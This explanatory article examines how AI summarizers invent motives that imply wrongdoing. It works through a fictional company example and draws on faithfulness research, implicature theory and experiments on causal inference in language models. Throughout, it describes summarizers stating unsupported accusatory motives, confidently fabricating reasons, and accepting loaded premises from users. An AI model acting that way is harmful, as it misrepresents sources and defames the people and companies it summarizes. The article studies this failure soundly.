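# Invented Motives in AI Summaries: Why Summarizers Imply Wrongdoing and How to Measure It

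## What an invented motive is

An invented motive is a purpose or intention that a summary attributes to someone when the source document gives none. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company has changed its name. An AI summarizer may say that the company did so to avoid being traced. The summarizer has added the motive, and the motive is what makes the sentence an accusation. Computer scientists study such additions as a fault of summarization. Philosophers of language have an older account of how sentences convey more than they state, and judges in defamation cases have to decide when a hint counts as a statement. The problem has also reached the courts in a Munich case about an AI overview that claimed publishers changed their names to hinder identification.

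A program can summarize a document by copying some of its sentences (extractive summarization) or by writing new ones (abstractive summarization). *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) describes abstractive models as paraphrasing, generalizing and sometimes adding content that isn't grounded in the source. Large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, mostly summarize abstractively. They may combine facts from separate sentences into one, and the word that joins the facts ("before", "because", "to") adds a claim about how they relate. That word can imply a motive that isn't in the source, even if the summary states each fact correctly.

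### The Norvale example

Norvale Foods is a fictional company. Imagine that a news item about it reads, in full: "Norvale Foods changed its auditor in March. In May it reported a €4 million loss. It did not reply to questions." An auditor is an outside firm that checks a company's accounts, so a change of auditor shortly before bad results can look suspicious, although companies also change auditors over fees or because a contract has run out. Here are four possible summaries:

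- **A:** "Norvale changed its auditor in March and reported a €4 million loss in May."
- **B:** "Norvale changed its auditor two months before reporting a €4 million loss."
- **C:** "Norvale quietly changed its auditor before a €4 million loss emerged."
- **D:** "Norvale changed its auditor in March to conceal a €4 million loss."

The names, dates and figures in all four summaries are correct, so a checker who compared only those details with the news item would pass every summary, including D. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that a summary can get all its named entities right and still make an unsupported claim by supplying a plausible cause for an event.

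### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it contains, and factual if what it contains is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had human annotators judge the two separately. They call any stretch of a summary that the document does not support a "hallucination", but exempt paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, count a summary as faithful only if the source entails it, meaning that the summary must be true whenever the source is.

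The Norvale item entails A but not D. Norvale could have done everything in the item (changed auditors in March, reported a loss in May, left questions unanswered) without meaning to hide anything.

D would be unfaithful to the item even if it turned out to be true. If a court later found that Norvale's directors did replace the auditor to hide the loss, D would be true, but nothing in the item's three sentences would support it. Conversely, if the loss was really €6 million and the reporter got it wrong, A is false but still faithful to the item.

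A summary can include an accusation that the source reports, as long as it says who made it. If the item had a fourth sentence, in which a former director says that Norvale changed its auditor to hide the loss, then "A former director accused Norvale of changing its auditor to hide a loss" would be a faithful summary, even if the accusation were damaging or wrong. D would still be unfaithful, because the item would only show that the director said this, and D makes the accusation without attributing it to the director.

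Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that is missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues noted that their field had no consensus, but they accept an addition if it improves the summary and agrees with background knowledge. In one of their examples, a summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article did not mention the year. Journalists often make such additions too. When the same researchers checked BBC journalists' one-sentence introductions against the articles beneath them, 76.9% contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a metric for machine-written text, counts any unsupported addition as an inconsistency, even if it is true.

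The tolerant rule makes good sense for the year of an election, because an annotator can look the year up. The strict rule is more workable for motives, which an annotator can seldom look up. No reference work lists Norvale's reasons for changing its auditor, so an annotator who wanted to excuse D as "unfaithful but true" would normally have no way to check whether it was true.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

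If a summary says Norvale changed its auditor in April, the source contradicts it. The source neither entails D nor rules it out. Researchers who work with entailment call such a sentence neutral. The term doesn't describe tone, so D is neutral even though it is a serious accusation.

Maynez and colleagues drew a related distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, and extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside it. D does some of each, because it takes the auditor and the loss from the item but links them with a concealment that isn't there. Classifying an error by where its material came from helps diagnose a model, but it gives little idea of how much the error matters to Norvale.

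Whether a source entails a claim is also less clear-cut than the definition suggests. Koupaee and colleagues give the example of a boy whose parents rescued him from a pit before the emergency services arrived. In the summary, the parents jumped in and pulled him out. They probably did jump in, but they might have used a rope. The researchers class this as an ambiguity of implicit reasoning, in which sensible people can defend either verdict. Professional linguists reviewed 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found 131 ambiguous, 29% of them because of implicit reasoning.

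Annotation guidelines try to settle such cases with rules. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) lets a summary draw reasonable implications as long as the original meaning explicitly supports them. A suspicious reader may well find D a reasonable implication of the Norvale item, and only the requirement for explicit support excludes it. Some researchers use a separate category, circumstantial inference, for additions that the source makes plausible but doesn't directly support.

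### What a text conveys without stating it

So far the test has been whether the source supports what a summary states. B passes this test, because it follows from the item that the change of auditor came two months before the report of the loss. Yet many readers will think worse of Norvale after reading B than after reading A.

The usual account of this goes back to *Logic and Conversation*, in which the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) coined the term "implicature" for what someone implies as distinct from what they say. In Grice's opening example, A asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank. B answers that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The statement about prison is literally true, but B may be using it to accuse the friend, by implication, of being the sort of person who would give in to temptation.

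Grice's explanation is that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, which includes being relevant and orderly, giving as much information as needed, and having adequate evidence for what they say. The hearer notices that the remark about prison would be pointless if taken at face value, assumes the speaker had a point, and works out what it must have been.

A reader of B reasons roughly as follows. The writer could have given the month of the auditor change, as the source does, but dated it relative to the loss instead. That timing is worth mentioning only if the two events are related, so presumably they are. The reader then supplies the connection that comes to mind most readily, which for auditors and losses is an attempt to hide something. The expectation of adequate evidence misleads the reader further, since the reader assumes the writer had grounds for pairing the events.

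Adding a denial to a sentence shows whether it implies a motive or states one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, a speaker can normally cancel a conversational implicature by adding a few words. B only hints at concealment, so it still makes sense with a denial added: "Norvale changed its auditor two months before reporting a €4 million loss, though the two were unconnected." D states concealment, so adding a denial produces a contradiction: "Norvale changed its auditor in March to conceal a €4 million loss, though it had no wish to conceal anything."

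Applying this theory to AI summaries raises two difficulties. The first is that Grice treats an implicature as something a speaker means, and it is doubtful that a summarizer means anything. A practical solution is to define implicature as something a reader takes a text to convey although the text does not state it. The second difficulty is older, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it at length. Grice's reasoning predicts too many implicatures. The same steps that lead from B to a cover-up lead equally well to the idea that the new auditor found a loss the old one had missed, which would reflect fairly well on Norvale. The theory therefore explains how B can hint at something, but one has to ask readers to learn what it hints at.

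### The forms an insinuation takes

B works by order and juxtaposition. *Conversational Implicature*, an encyclopedia entry on Grice's theory, gives the standard example: "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married". Most people assume they fell in love first, though "and" does not strictly mean "and then". Readers infer cause from sequence in much the same way. This form is the hardest to object to, because every word is accurate and the source also puts the two events next to each other. A does too, but it gives each event its own date instead of using one event to date the other, as B does.

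C hints at wrongdoing through loaded words. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) lists this as connotation bias, the choice among words that refer to the same thing but colour it differently. According to the source, Norvale reported its loss, but "emerged" omits who disclosed it and suggests that it came to light against the company's will. "Quietly" also adds a small unsupported claim, that Norvale avoided publicity. The source contains nothing about how Norvale announced the change, or whether it did.

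An evaluation that asks annotators whether a summary "sounds biased" will get noisy answers, because people often disagree about loaded words. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for bias on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave different people different definitions. For linguistic bias, the average over the same 300 articles was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned who appears grammatically as the actor, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. "Quietly" is a matter of word choice and "emerged" arguably one of grammatical actors, so an annotator's verdict on C could depend on the definition given. Even people with the same definition of linguistic bias agreed only weakly, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

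D uses a purpose clause, "to conceal". The phrases "in order to", "in an attempt to" and "in a bid to" also express purpose. Causal words such as "therefore" are similar. In "Norvale expected a loss and therefore changed its auditor", Grice would hold that the writer has only indicated, not strictly said, that the change followed from the expected loss. But the indication comes from the meaning of "therefore", so nobody can assert the sentence and then deny the link.

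A summarizer can also add a small invented motive to the item's last sentence by changing "It did not reply to questions" to "it refused to answer questions". Refusing would mean that somebody at Norvale received the questions and decided not to answer. That may have happened, but the company may also have had only an hour to reply, or the email may have gone to the wrong address. Next to B or C, the changed verb also makes the larger hint more credible.

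In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp asks how far a writer is responsible for hints of this kind. She discusses people, including mobsters, who say something innocuous while conveying another message off the record. Camp argues that indirection gives speakers a good deal of protection, unless every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to the hidden message. By that standard, B's writer would probably escape responsibility, because B has an innocent reading about the new auditor. C's writer has less protection, and D's writer has none because D states its message openly.

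### How D differs from a wrong date

In an ordinary error count, D and a summary that says "April" instead of "March" each have one mistake. The mistakes differ in what they assert, how someone could catch them, and how they affect Norvale.

"April" is an error about an event, whereas D makes a claim about someone's state of mind. D implies that the loss already existed or was foreseeable in March, that somebody at Norvale knew of it, that this person thought a new auditor would help hide it, and that Norvale changed auditors for this reason. The source supports none of these claims.

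A checker can catch "April" by comparing it with one word of the source. D usually can't be checked this way, because news items rarely record what people privately intended. Even if the item included a statement from Norvale that the change was routine, this would show only that Norvale had said so. The best evidence against D in the item is that Norvale itself reported the loss two months later, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to conceal it. D omits this evidence, though even this does not refute D, because such a plan could have failed.

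Motives are easier to check in fiction, since a novelist can tell the reader what a character is thinking. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in summaries of novels, sorts errors into eight types, and an invented motive could fall under two of them. "Causal hallucination" covers unsupported causal links, including outcomes attributed to irrelevant causes, and "event fabrication" includes thoughts the summarizer made up for a character.

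None of the eight types is defined by whether the summary accuses anyone. "Norvale changed its auditor in March to save money" would be the same type of error as D, and just as unfaithful, but hardly anyone would think less of Norvale for it. Describing this difference requires the concept of an imputation, which is what a text states or hints about an identifiable person or organization. An imputation is adverse if it would make an ordinary reader think less of its subject. The sentence about saving money has an invented motive but no adverse imputation. D states an adverse imputation, and B and C may hint at much the same one. B states no motive at all, but it may still leave readers believing that Norvale had something to hide.

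## Theory: why a summarizer would supply a motive

Suppose a summarizer turns the Norvale item into D, "Norvale changed its auditor in March to conceal a €4 million loss." An explanation of D has to account for the accusation as well as the motive, because a harmless motive such as "to save money" would also have explained the change. Six mechanisms could plausibly produce D, alone or together. Most of the evidence for them comes from studies of human readers or of other kinds of error, such as wrong names and made-up birthdays, so applying them to motives is largely conjecture.

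### Taking sequence for cause

Readers who take "and" to mean "and then" often also infer a purpose. The Grice Club (2020), a blog about Grice's philosophy, has the example "Lizzie felt lousy and ate some chicken soup", which most people would take to mean that she ate the soup to feel better.

Grice's maxims, the rules that cooperative speakers follow, can conflict, and they conflict for anyone summarizing the Norvale item. Readers would like to know why the company changed its auditor, so the maxim of giving enough information calls for a reason, but the maxim of having adequate evidence rules one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Grice's example of such a conflict, in which a man who doesn't know what town a friend lives in answers "Somewhere in the South of France". A careful journalist would be similarly vague about Norvale's reasons. A summarizer that put being informative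 ahead of having evidence would write something like D.

The linguist Stephen Levinson holds that people tend to read joined events as successive and, "if at all plausible, as causally linked". Ted Sanders's causality-by-default hypothesis makes a similar claim about separate sentences. He argues that experienced readers want to build the most informative picture of a text they can, so they start by assuming that consecutive sentences are related as cause and effect. Torabi Asr and Demberg, in *Implicitness of Discourse Relations*, looked for signs of this default in Wall Street Journal articles whose annotators had labelled how neighbouring passages relate. They reasoned that writers leave out "because" or "so" when readers will infer the causal link anyway. The journalists left out the connective in 65% of causal relations, compared with 46% of relations of all kinds and 25% of those that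 only put events in time order.

A language model learns from text by writers with these habits, and it may learn to insert the connectives they omit. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, found that Meta's Llama 2 inferred cause and effect from the order in which texts mention two events. The researchers suspect that its original training text supports this tendency.

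For Norvale, the hypothesis predicts a causal link, but not one that implies wrongdoing. If the first event caused the second, the new auditor's arrival led to the report of the loss, as in the innocent reading of B. D requires the reverse link, in which Norvale changed auditors because it expected a loss. Readers also accept backward links. In the Wall Street Journal articles, 62% of the causal relations that ran from effect to cause had no connective, compared with 69% of those that ran from cause to effect.

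The choice of verb may also lead a summarizer to supply a motive. *Causal Inferences and Expectations in Discourse Processing* (Yao, 2025) reviews experiments on verbs that make people expect a reason. Participants wrote an explanation more often when continuing "Tom praised Mary" than when continuing "Tom saw Mary". "Fired" is also such a verb, so a summarizer that has replaced "changed its auditor" with "fired its auditor" has begun a sentence that people would expect to include a reason. The effect may be modest in news prose. Torabi Asr and Demberg found that a reason followed 14.0% of passages with a verb of this type and 11.7% of the others.

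Linguists dispute whether readers infer causes by default. Torabi Asr and Demberg describe an experiment by Millis and colleagues (1995), who joined pairs of sentences with a full stop, "and", "after" or "because", then asked readers a "why?" question. Readers reliably inferred a cause only when they had seen "because". Yao adds that people often expect to hear what happened next rather than what an event led to. After "I woke up at 9 as usual", for example, they expect to hear about the rest of the morning. Yao also points out that most studies showing an advantage for causal readings use a preceding context that favours them. The Norvale item may provide such a context, since auditors and losses are related business matters. In that case, the causal reading would come from what readers know about companies, not from a general default.

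### Learning from summaries that add things

Before large language models, developers usually trained a summarizer on pairs of articles and human-written "reference" summaries. If the references contain material missing from the articles, the model learns to add material.

The standard evidence for this is historical. Maynez and colleagues checked BBC introductions from XSum, a collection of 226,711 articles, each paired with its journalist's opening sentence. In a sample of 500, annotators found material from outside the article in 73.1% of the journalists' sentences. Four models trained on XSum added outside material at similar rates, between 63.3% and 71.5%. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true, but over 90% of the models' additions were wrong. The models had apparently learned to add outside material as the journalists did, but without the journalists' knowledge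 of the story.

A model can also keep the style of its training summaries when it summarizes other articles. Katwe and colleagues compared 50 BBC articles from XSum with 50 from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. About 39% of the words in the XSum reference summaries were new, meaning they were not in the article, compared with 17% in the CNN and Daily Mail references. A model trained on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries took 97% of its words from the source even when it summarized BBC articles. A model trained on XSum used 25% new words on CNN and Daily Mail articles, more than the human writers had. New words leave more room for unsupported claims, though they aren't necessarily unsupported themselves.

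Scoring can reinforce the habit. Developers often grade a summary by how many word sequences it shares with a reference summary. *FactPEGASUS* (2022), which describes a method for training more factual summarizers, points out that if the reference contains a hallucination, a model that leaves it out scores lower than one that reproduces it.

But imitation can't explain all of these errors. Only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences misused material from the article, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the models' summaries. Maynez and colleagues also compared two models of the same design, both trained on the same BBC pairs. One had first learned from a large body of general text, and 26.9% of its summaries were faithful, compared with 20.7% of the other's. Current language models learn from far more varied text than XSum, which now serves partly as a test. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual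 training of large models, uses 1,250 XSum summaries to check whether a model can distinguish faithful summaries from hallucinated ones.

Maynez and colleagues did not count motives separately, so their study shows that summarizers add material but not what kind. Business writing does link corporate events to purposes. *Data Processing and Annotation Schemes for FinCausal Shared Task* (2020), a guide to labelling causes in financial text, includes a sentence about a company that bought another "in order to strengthen its competitive strength". That purpose is harmless, and a summarizer imitating the sentence would write "Norvale changed its auditor in order to improve its accounting".

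To learn D, a model would need examples with suspected purposes. News reports may well supply too many of these, because a change of auditor is seldom news unless it precedes a scandal. If so, "changed its auditor" would appear near "conceal" more often than companies actually change auditors to conceal things, and the training text would favour accusing motives in particular. This is a guess, but counting the purposes that reporters give for auditor changes could test it.

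### Training without a penalty for unsupported claims

Reference summaries affect a model through the training objective. At each position in a reference, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word the human writer used by minimizing −Σ log p(word | article, earlier words). This sum doesn't measure whether the article supports the resulting clause. Maynez and colleagues note that the objective therefore doesn't necessarily reward faithfulness. One of their models produced a summary saying that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine", which is circular but has the form of a causal explanation.

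In the Norvale summary, "to conceal" can follow "changed its auditor in March" if it is a likely continuation, even if the item doesn't support it. But the missing penalty is not enough to produce D. Probabilities must sum to one, so if the references never contained unsupported motives, raising the probability of the words they contained would lower the probability of "to conceal". The tendency that the objective passes on must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the training text.

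Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that errors would arise even from flawless training text. Their analysis covers any model fitted to the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. They compare writing valid statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors, and prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

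Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Both corrections are small if erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones and the model is well calibrated. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Like birthdays, a company's undisclosed reasons can't be inferred from a general pattern.

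Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that Norvale changed its auditor to hide the loss. On a test question about why the company made the change, that guess would earn 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance would earn nothing. The researchers propose telling models to answer only above a stated confidence t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 90%, the deduction is nine points, so the same guess would earn 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points on average.

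This argument fits summaries less well than exams. An exam candidate loses the point by leaving a question blank, but summary A is complete without Norvale's motive. Even if someone asks for the motive, the best guess is the most likely one, which may well be a routine reason such as fees. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model would guess, but their proof concerns factual errors in general. It doesn't explain why the guess would be an accusation, unless the model has learned to treat concealment as the most likely answer.

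### What raters prefer

After initial training, developers typically ask people to compare pairs of responses. A second model learns to predict these raters' choices, and developers then adjust the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer summaries that explain events, this process will favour explanations, including invented ones.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. It adds that LLM judges (language models that grade other models' output) make the problem worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces a questionnaire about how reliable users find a model, also attributes some hallucination to training on human ratings, because raters prefer responses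 that agree with them.

Both findings concern responses in general. Direct evidence would require raters to choose between summaries such as A and D with the source in front of them. Without it, the step from a preference for confident answers to invented motives is conjecture. Raters who dislike hedging would favour D over "Norvale may have changed its auditor to conceal a loss", although D turns a suspicion into a statement. They would also favour "to save money" over "perhaps to save money", so their preference would make motives sound more certain but not more incriminating.

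Preference training may even work against D. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which such training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A claim that directors replaced an auditor to hide a loss is a small-scale conspiracy theory, and raters who check it against the item should mark it down. The outcome probably depends on whether raters read the source carefully or judge mainly by how well the summary reads.

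### Saving words

A summarizer has to shorten text, and one way is to merge two sentences with a connective. Many connectives can express more than one relation. *Financial Document Causality Detection Shared Task (FinCausal 2020)* (2020), which asked researchers to find causes in financial text, discusses a sentence about a man named Zhao who was 60 million yuan in debt "after losing 9,000 BTC in a single day". "After" mainly indicates the order of events, but here it also indicates the cause of the debt.

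The first two sentences of the Norvale item together have 15 words. A has 14, and B has 12 because "two months before" replaces both dates. A summarizer trying to be even briefer might write "Norvale reported a €4 million loss after changing its auditor", which has 10 words and could suggest that the change caused the loss. A summarizer with no tendency to accuse anyone can therefore arrive at B by trying to be brief.

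Saving space doesn't explain D, which has 12 words, the same number as B. It gives no reason to choose "to conceal", and leaving out the auditor would save more space.

Shortening can produce an accusation more directly if the source already contains one. In the version of the item where a former director makes the allegation, cutting the attribution shortens "A former director accused Norvale of changing its auditor to hide a loss" from 13 words to eight. The result, "Norvale changed its auditor to hide a loss", states the accusation as fact. These arguments rest on word counts, and testing them would require giving the same model the same source with different length limits.

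### The request

People often ask for a summary by asking a question, and the question affects both what a model writes and what readers take the answer to mean. Linguists call the question that a passage answers its "question under discussion". Yao describes an experiment in which participants read a passage beginning "Jessica served chili to Emily. She explained to Jessica". The second "Jessica" shows that "she" is Emily. Participants who were told that the second sentence answered "what next?" read that name faster than those who expected an answer to "why?", presumably because people expect Emily to react and Jessica to have the reasons for serving the chili.

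The question a summary answers can also change what the summary implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Barb, who says "I have to work" when Alan asks if she is going to a party, implying that she isn't. If he had asked about her plans for the day, the same words would have told him only that she was working. Suppose a user asks "Did Norvale hide its losses?" and the system replies with A, that Norvale changed its auditor in March and reported a €4 million loss in May. The user is likely to understand this as a yes, even though the summary is faithful and doesn't say that Norvale hid anything.

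Some questions presuppose wrongdoing, so a direct answer accepts that it happened. "Have you cheated again?" presupposes that the person has cheated before. "Why did Norvale hide its loss?" presupposes that Norvale hid a loss, so any reason a model gives is a motive for concealment. Such a question also creates the exam conditions that Kalai and colleagues describe, because it asks for a motive and a reply without one looks incomplete. If preference training has made the model more likely to agree with users, it will also be less likely to reject the premise.

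Of the six mechanisms, an accusing request is the most direct explanation for accusing motives, since the user supplies the suspicion. If this explanation is right, "Why did Norvale change its auditor?" should produce fewer accusations than "Why did Norvale hide its loss?". Experiments suggest that questions steer human readers, but the claim that they also steer summarizing models is an inference from the models' general tendency to agree.

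This mechanism can't explain accusations in summaries written without a leading question, such as automatic digests of the day's news. In search, an accusing term like the one in the Munich case can affect which documents a system retrieves as well as how it summarizes them. If a retrieved document makes the accusation, the summarizer may have repeated a motive rather than invented it. Telling the two apart requires a record of the documents the system had when it wrote the summary.

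## Controlled experiments: models turning sequence and suspicion into cause

Researchers can test explanations like these by changing one feature of a model's input and comparing what it writes. The experiments described here examine whether models mistake sequence for cause, turn correlations into causal headlines, or suspect the people in a story, but they don't count the motives that models add to news items such as Norvale's. Models often add causes, but it is less clear that they prefer causes that discredit someone, and the experiment that tested motives most directly found the opposite.

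### Cause from order

Joshi and colleagues used invented, numbered events so that Llama 2 could not rely on memorized causal facts. They fine-tuned the model on 36,000 short scenarios built from sentences such as "event1 preceded event2", which gave the order of events but no causes. They then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to three claims about a pair of events: that the first caused the second, that the second caused the first, and that neither caused the other.

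The model had learned which event the sentences mentioned first rather than which happened first. After training on sentences that always mentioned the earlier event first, it identified that event as the cause in 92.59% of pairs when the test also mentioned it first ("event1 causes event2"), but in 1.85% when the test used the reverse wording ("event2 is caused by event1"). When the training sentences mentioned the later event first, the two figures were 0% and 100%. Versions of Llama 2 up to ten times as large behaved the same way.

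Reversing the wording in only 10% of the training sentences weakened this habit. But when the order of mention was fully randomized, the models made a different mistake, the post hoc fallacy of assuming that an earlier event caused a later one. They made it more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Including explicit statements in the training text about which events did and didn't cause others reduced the error.

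These results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and it learned the order of events during training, whereas a summarizer reads it in the document. Numbered events also contain nothing that suggests wrongdoing. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The nearest test is *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), in which four models had to identify the time relations between events in a narrative. GPT-6-Luna got 43.6% of before-and-after pairs right when the events appeared in chronological order, and 28.2% when they appeared in reverse. The DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models also did worse on reversed pairs. The effect was not statistically significant for any of the four once the researchers controlled for other differences, such as the distance between the sentences. The test also covers only time relations, and a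 model can invent a cause even when it gets the order right.

Models differ in how readily they infer causes. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to find a causal relation in a text, while the older Falcon-40B tended not to. Some models did markedly worse when a text put the effect before the cause, especially if it only implied the link.

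### Headlines from correlations

Headline experiments come closer to the Norvale case because a headline is a very short summary. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) collected 100 research abstracts about correlations with no plausible causal link, such as that between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents. They told three models to act as journalists and write a catchy headline for each abstract, then classified the headlines by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro presented the correlation as causal in 34% of its headlines and GPT-4o mini in 35%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often, at a rate close to the 22% an earlier study found in press releases written by people.

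In a second version, the researchers falsely told the models that the experiment had found a causal relationship. All three models then wrote causal headlines more often. In one headline, Will Smith's films were "The Surprising Force Behind Kosovo's Electricity Surge". The increase was largest for GPT-4o mini, at 17%, while Claude still wrote fewer causal headlines than the other two had without the false hint.

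Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a neutral question with an accusing one. Telling a model that a causal relationship exists is similar to asking it the loaded question "Why did Norvale hide its loss?" The false claims in the experiment were harmless, though, and a model may be more likely to accept that an actor caused an electricity surge than that a company hid a loss. The request for a catchy headline also encouraged exaggeration. The Kosovo abstract was written as a joke about a "shockingly electrifying relationship", so the model may have been continuing the joke. All three models date from 2024.

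### When the user wants advice or an explanation

Newer models can distinguish correlation from causation, but they often don't mention the difference unless asked. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) on six business scenarios. In one, companies that had adopted AI had cut labour costs by an average of 15%, but their size or industry could have explained the cut. In half of the 480 prompts, Okumura asked for an academic examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the other half, he asked for management advice based on the same data. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a third factor that might affect both adoption and costs.

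Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic responses were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the advisory ones. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, where the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five, the user wanted a recommendation or help in justifying one, and only one response in 200 was cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice in terms of causal relationships, 73.3% to 100% of the new responses were cautious.

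The comparison probably overstates the effect of a helpful framing. The academic prompt and the request to reconsider both told the models to think about causes, so some of the difference comes from following that instruction. A plain request to summarize the data would have been a better baseline. The experiment also measured missing warnings, which aren't the same as invented causes. Summary A is faithful even though it doesn't warn readers that Norvale's change of auditor and its loss may be unrelated. All the prompts were in Japanese, and the scenarios all concerned AI at work. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the responses, including its own, though Okumura graded 50 of them independently and agreed with 90% of its scores.

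In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the causes that models add when they explain data. They used phone and wearable data from three groups of US college students and picked out days on which a student had moved less, slept less or felt worse than usual. Three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano) wrote 14,922 explanations of these days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each explanation against 16 yes-or-no questions about ways it might go beyond the data.

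When the prompt only asked what might have caused the unusual day, explanations failed an average of slightly more than two of the 16 checks. The most common fault was giving an unsupported cause. Explanations failed 30% to 39% of the checks for unsupported causes, depending on the dataset, but almost none of the checks for event order. The models usually described the day correctly, then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without sufficient support. D likewise gives accurate dates and figures but an unsupported reason.

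Giving the models progressively more context, such as phone use, class schedules and deadlines, did not reliably help. The score barely changed in one dataset and fell in the other two. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can ground an explanation but can also supply material for a plausible story. If the same holds for news, a longer article about Norvale wouldn't necessarily protect the company. A paragraph about a boardroom dispute, for example, would give a summarizer one more thing to connect to the auditor.

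Telling the models to stay within the evidence and admit uncertainty cut the average score by 37% to 42%. GPT-5 nano's scores fell by about 60%, while Qwen's hardly changed in one of the datasets. Hedging could also hide the problem, because "may suggest stress" is still unsupported if nothing in the data indicates stress.

The open prompt asked for a cause, which a request for a summary normally doesn't, so these rates are probably higher than the rates for summaries. Overreach was also difficult to judge. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether each one overreached at all. And while students might dislike being described as withdrawn, that description doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing.

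### Suspicious circumstances

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave people and models two stories that invite suspicion. In the first, you are up for promotion. The day before your meeting with your superiors, you notice a sudden jump in emails between your boss and the coworker at the next desk, and your boss then turns you down. In the second, the families of three construction company owners check into the same bed and breakfast, all three companies raise their prices, and your shares in one of them make money. After each story, participants rated how likely the events were to be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning "uncertain".

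The 91 people gave an average rating of 4.34, and the nine models averaged 5.37. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24 and Llama 4 Scout 6.46. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, but they remained 11% above the human average. The models did respond to evidence. When the researchers gave four of them versions in which the timing was evidence against a connection, such as when the decision on the promotion came before the emails, the average ratings fell to between 2.55 and 2.67. With direct evidence of a connection, they rose to between 6.61 and 6.98.

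Mai and colleagues treat any average above 4 as a sign of seeing patterns that aren't there. That is debatable, since a sensible person could find it "somewhat likely" (5) that the emails had something to do with the promotion. The gap between models and people is more informative, but it could come from a readiness to connect events or from a readiness to suspect people, because both stories hint at misconduct. The researchers describe one story's outcome as negative and the other's as positive, and they average the two ratings. But the second outcome is positive only for the shareholder. If the owners' visits did lead to the profits, the obvious explanation is that they met to fix prices. Neither story has a counterpart in which the connection would be innocent.

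Research on the Knobe effect separates these possibilities better, because it changes only whether an outcome is good or bad. The effect is named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who described a company chairman approving a profitable programme that he knows will affect the environment, which he doesn't care about. Most people consider this side effect intentional if it harms the environment, but not if it helps. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found the same asymmetry in language models, weak after the initial training and stronger after fine-tuning. This is some evidence of a tilt towards blame, and it suggests that later training can strengthen the tilt. But the chairman knew what would happen, whereas the Norvale item contains nothing about what the directors knew in March.

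Another way to test for bias is a retelling chain, in which a model rewrites a story, then rewrites its own version, and so on. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield used this kind of method in 2023 and reported that a model favours the same sorts of content as people do, including negative content. Favouring negative content could mean only that the model keeps the bad news and drops the rest. The relevant test for invented motives is whether the model turns an ambiguous event into a bad one.

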